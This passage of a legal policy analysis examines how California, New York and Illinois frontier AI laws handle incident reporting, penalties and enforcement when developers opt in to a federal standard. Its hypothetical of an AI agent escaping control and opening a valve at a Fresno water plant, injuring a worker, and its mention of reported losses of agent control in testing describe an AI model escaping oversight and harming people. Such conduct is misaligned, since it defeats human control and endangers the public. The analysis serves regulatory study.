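Because the Illinois agency "shall" designate qualifying documents, a developer could ask a court to enforce that duty if Congress passed a suitable law and the agency did not designate it. The duty has no practical effect until a qualifying document exists, because the agency cannot designate one that fails the conditions. The audit condition applies from January 2027, a year before Illinois's own audits begin.

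Akerman suggests that the clause could also help Illinois defend the act in court. A challenger might argue that the act excessively burdens interstate commerce because a developer cannot easily maintain separate safety procedures for each state. Illinois could answer that it accepts an equivalent federal standard. Akerman thinks the act is well placed to survive such a challenge anyway, and the clause adds little to that defence while there is no federal standard to accept.

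For a developer that operates in all three states, the Illinois clause makes a single national report less likely in the near term. If a federal agency published a 72-hour reporting standard that matched the states' incident list and emergency rule but did not mention audits, California and New York could designate it. A developer that opted in would then send one federal report and a copy to New York, but Illinois would still require a full report to two offices within 72 hours. A federal law with audits could relieve the developer of far more duties in Illinois than in California and New York, where it would still replace only the incident report.

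## What the state can see and enforce once a developer follows a federal standard

After a developer opts in to a designated federal standard, New York still gets a copy of each incident report, but California may get nothing. Both states can treat a breach of the federal standard as a violation of their own law, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers and probably do not cover every kind of breach. If federal officials weaken the standard, developers may be able to rely on the weaker version until the state revokes the standard's designation.

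### Where an incident report goes

Suppose both states have designated a federal 72-hour rule and a developer has opted in to it in both. One of its AI agents escapes control, enters the network of a water treatment plant near Fresno, California, and opens a valve, injuring a worker. The developer reports this to the federal agency the next day and must send a copy to New York's DFS office at the same time. New York officials therefore learn of the accident, but Cal OES may never hear of it.

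The New York State Senate's text of section 1422 requires the DFS office to review the incident reports that developers submit, so the office has to review the copy. It may pass the copy to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the state attorney general.

New York's view is still incomplete. The copy rule covers only reports that the federal standard requires, so if federal officials telephone the developer with questions, New York does not get the answers. The developer owes the copy "concurrently" with the original, so a developer that never files the original sends no copy either. New York can therefore learn from the copies that a report was late, but not that a developer kept an incident to itself.

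Counsel Stack's copy of California's clause contains no equivalent. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online commentary, describes a designated federal standard simply as "sufficient to meet these requirements". Cal OES would have to learn of the Fresno accident some other way, perhaps from the plant, a whistleblower or a federal agency.

Its federal contacts are fairly good. According to the CalMatters transcript, Jonathan Snow, the deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that its cybersecurity center coordinates directly with CISA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. He did not mention the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act.

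New York could also share its copy with California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential frontier AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help California only with incidents that New York's law covers, and only when the DFS office chose to share. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES "pursuant to this section" from public records requests, but that may not include a copy from another state. Cal OES would want to identify another exemption before accepting one.

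### What California loses without a copy

Cal OES's annual report must give anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If developers had ten reportable incidents in a year, six of them at developers that had opted in, the report might cover only the other four. A legislator who remembered ten incidents from the year before could conclude that AI had become safer. Cal OES could reduce the confusion by stating how many developers had opted in. New York's report would include the six incidents as long as New York's law covered them. The DFS office can also add other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

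California's first report, due on 1 January 2027, won't be missing incidents because of the federal option, since no developer has been able to opt in. Later reports could be, when legislators may be using them to decide whether the law works. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Letting developers stop filing state reports without filing equivalent ones elsewhere makes that harder.

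Cal OES would also be less able to respond. According to SB 53's findings in the GovBuddy copy, one purpose of incident reporting is to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Snow told the August hearing that California has more than 1,300 water districts, some very small, and that his agency was trying to get cybersecurity help to them. If Cal OES knew how an agent had entered the Fresno plant's network, it could warn other districts.

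This loss is easy to overstate. A report that can arrive as late as 15 days after discovery is of limited use in an emergency, and even under the ordinary rule the 24-hour notice can go to an authority other than Cal OES. In August the agency was still writing its procedures for responding to serious AI incidents. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports, he gave no number and pointed out that the OpenAI hack had not met the threshold. He had already acknowledged that the state learned of that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies disclosed them voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan thought these disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce.

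### Whether a designation could require copies

Cal OES might try to make New York's copy rule a condition of its own designation. One argument for this is that the clause only frees the federal document from having to require reports to California, and leaves open whether California can ask for them itself. Another is that Cal OES can refuse to designate a document at all, so attaching a condition might seem like a smaller use of the same power.

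An enforceable rule in a designation requiring developers to send copies would probably fail. Under the next part of the clause, a developer that meets the federal standard "shall be deemed in compliance with this section". If Cal OES required copies under that section, a developer could answer that the statute already treats it as compliant. California regulations must also be consistent with the statute they implement, and a challenger would point out that SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal documents but gives it no express power to add duties for developers that follow them.

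Cal OES has better options. Before designating a standard, it could ask the federal agency to sign an agreement to forward reports from developers that opt in, and decline to designate the standard if the agency refused. It could also invite developers to promise, when they declare their intent to follow the standard, to send Cal OES copies of their reports. If a large developer put this promise in its frontier AI framework, it would have to keep it, because SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

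The simplest solution is for the legislature to add New York's sentence to SB 53. If legislators take up the governor's recommendation to expand incident reporting, they could add the sentence in the same bill.

### Which breaches carry a penalty

Both statutes make failure to meet a designated federal standard a violation, but neither provides a civil penalty for every violation. California's penalty section, 22757.15, lists four kinds of failure by a large frontier developer:

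- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires;
- making a materially false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- failing to report an incident "as required" by the reporting section;
- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) has the same list. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York also rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the act.

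A large developer that filed three federal reports late could owe up to $3 million in California and up to $7 million in New York if a court treated each late report as a separate violation. New York's law does not specify whether a court must have found an earlier violation before the higher maximum for later violations applies. Neither law counts each day of delay as a new violation, so the maximum is the same for a report that is a day late as for one that is a year late. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for the largest developers.

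The next table shows how these penalties would probably apply to a large developer that had opted in.

| What the developer does | California penalty | New York penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Files the federal report late | Probably | Probably |
| Files on time but leaves out something important | Probably | Probably |
| Files on time but leaves out a minor detail | Doubtful | Doubtful |
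| Files on time but deletes logs that the federal rule told it to keep | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sends New York no copy | Not applicable | Yes |

The uncertain answers depend on the words "as required". A developer could argue that a late report is still a report, and that courts traditionally read penalty provisions narrowly. But "as required" would have little purpose if a report filed at any time were enough. After a declaration, the attorney general can also argue that the state's reporting section requires whatever the federal standard requires.

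An incomplete report is harder to classify. If the developer reported the Fresno accident but left out that its agent had opened the valve, it would struggle to claim that it had reported the incident as required. A missing contact number would be less likely to count as a violation, and even if a court found one, the penalty should be very small.

If the federal standard requires developers to keep their logs for two years, a developer that reports an incident but deletes its logs after a month violates state law under the clause. The penalty for failing to report doesn't obviously apply, because the developer did report the incident. Unless the developer had promised in its framework to keep the logs, the attorney general would have a violation with no matching penalty.

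New York's copy rule fits its penalty section much better. A copy is a document the act itself requires the developer to send, and the rule is part of the reporting section, so the attorney general could rely on either of two items in the penalty section's list.

### Smaller developers

A small developer that opts in to a federal standard and misses its deadline faces no civil penalty under either act, just as it faces none for breaking the ordinary reporting rule.

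The violation still triggers whistleblower protections in California. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these protections apply when a company breaks SB 53's requirements. A small developer therefore could not lawfully punish a safety employee for telling the attorney general about a missing federal report.

The attorney general could also sue under laws other than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices by companies of any size, and lets the state seek a court order and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, so a breach of a designated standard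 could be the unlawful practice. A small developer would reply that the legislature deliberately spared it from penalties. That argument is reasonable against a fine but weaker against an order to file the report.

New York's attorney general has a general power to seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law. That power would be easier to use against a small developer that kept ignoring the federal rule than against one that filed a single late report.

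### How a state would discover a breach

New York can compare the date on its copy of the report with the date of the incident and ask questions if the gap looks too long. California's attorney general could not make that comparison and would rely even more on tips and press reports, a reliance that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised in SB 53.

Subpoenas are slower than routine reports, and a company can resist them. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these events were probably not reportable under SB 53, but the dispute suggests how much work the state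 might have to do to reconstruct an incident without receiving a report.

Federal law could also restrict how a state uses a report it obtains. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, generally prohibits states from using information obtained solely through a company's reports to CISA to take enforcement action against that company. It makes an exception if the state expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA. A designation would similarly let developers that opt in meet California's reporting duty by reporting to a federal agency. If Congress copied the prohibition into an AI reporting law, California would want it to copy the exception too.

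### If the federal standard is weakened

Suppose both states have designated a 72-hour federal rule, and the federal agency extends the deadline to 30 days, effective 1 March 2028. On 3 April, a developer that has opted in discovers an incident and has a reasonable belief that it occurred. The developer reports it on 1 May. Under the ordinary rules, the report would have been due on 6 April in New York and 18 April in California.

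If the designations automatically follow federal amendments, the developer appears to comply with both states' laws until the agencies revoke the designations. If the designations cover only the original text, the developer has violated both laws. If they don't address amendments, the developer and the states will probably disagree about which version applies.

California had this disagreement with the car industry in 2018. Under a 2012 California Air Resources Board (CARB) rule, cars that met federal greenhouse gas standards for model years 2017 to 2025 were "deemed to comply" with California's own, according to DieselNet, a website on engine emissions. This let carmakers meet one set of standards nationwide. CARB kept the option after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that its standards would remain as adopted. In August 2018, however, federal agencies proposed freezing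 the standards at 2020 levels.

The Auto Alliance (2018), a carmakers' group, had argued that the option would continue even if the federal standards changed. CARB disagreed and amended its rule before the federal proposal became final. Under the amended rule, the option applies only if the federal regulations last amended in October 2016 are in effect, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*. CARB's chair, Mary Nichols, said the vote protected California and 12 other states from the federal rollback.

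Cal OES and the DFS office could write the same condition into a designation from the start, so that it applied only while a named version of the federal rule was in effect. The 30-day amendment would then end the designation on 1 March without a new rulemaking. The condition limits what the agency designates and adds no duty for developers, so it should be much easier to defend than a copy rule. Developers would need clear notice that the ordinary state deadlines applied again.

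A smaller problem is that neither statute sets a reporting deadline for incidents still unreported when a designation ends. Suppose California's designation continues to apply after the federal standard is amended, until Cal OES revokes it with effect from 1 July. A developer discovered an incident on 10 June and planned to report it by the federal deadline of 10 July. California's ordinary deadline passed on 25 June, while the developer was still deemed compliant. A court would be unlikely to penalise it for missing that date, but the law does not give it a new one. Cal OES could avoid this by applying the revocation only to incidents discovered after it takes effect.

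### If the federal standard is withdrawn

If the federal agency withdraws the document entirely, the document can no longer meet the conditions for designation, so both states must revoke the designation. It is less clear what applies before they do so than when a rule is weakened.

A developer might argue that it cannot violate a withdrawn standard because the standard no longer requires anything. The state would have the stronger argument, since the clause lets developers replace one kind of report with another and was almost certainly not meant to let them file none.

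If federal officials withdraw the guidance but keep accepting reports, a developer could continue to follow the old text and would have a reasonable claim to deemed compliance. If they close the reporting system, the developer has nowhere to send a federal report. A careful developer would revoke its declaration that day and return to the state rules, though others might stay silent and hope that the state was slow to act.

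A condition like CARB's would also solve this problem, because a withdrawn rule is no longer in effect. Without such a condition, each agency could adopt an emergency rule if it can justify the urgency. In the meantime, it could announce that it expects ordinary reports.

### If the federal agency stops enforcing the standard

Suppose the federal rule still requires developers to report within 72 hours, but the agency announces that it will not penalise any developer that reports within 30 days. The rule still meets every condition in the state clauses, because the conditions concern what a document requires and is intended to do, and don't mention enforcement. The states therefore have no duty to revoke the rule's designation. A developer that reports on day 20 still breaks the federal rule and violates both state laws.

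The clauses work best when a large developer files a report late. Either attorney general can then sue the developer without waiting for federal officials, unless federal law preempts the suit.

The result would be different if the rule itself let the federal agency grant extensions. A developer with a valid extension to 30 days would be complying with the rule, so the states would have to treat it as compliant. Before designating such a rule, a state agency should check how widely federal officials could use this power, because frequent extensions could weaken the standard even if its text stayed the same.

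California would also find it harder than New York to use its enforcement power. A federal agency that has lost interest in late reports may not forward them or keep good records of when they arrived, while New York's DFS office would still receive its own copies.

### Which gaps remain

Supporters of the clauses can reply that a state agency doesn't have to designate a standard it distrusts. That protects the state when the agency decides, but the agency cannot know what a later administration will do. The California Air Resources Board had a federal determination that the car standards would stay in place, but the federal government later proposed freezing them.

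The duty to revoke is a better safeguard, and the agencies could avoid most of the delay in using it if they adopted a condition like CARB's, which they could do without new legislation. The state's power to enforce the federal standard on its own is also valuable, especially when a federal agency has stopped trying to enforce it.

Some of the weaknesses would exist without the federal-equivalence clauses. A company determined to hide an incident can hide it from a state as easily as from a federal agency. Deleting logs may carry no penalty under the clauses, but neither state's ordinary reporting rule requires developers to keep logs.

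California's lack of a copy requirement is different because the state would lose information it now receives. Cal OES can reduce the loss through agreements with federal agencies or New York, but only if those governments cooperate. Cal OES would have good reason not to designate a federal standard until the legislature requires copies of the reports or the office has another reliable way to see them.
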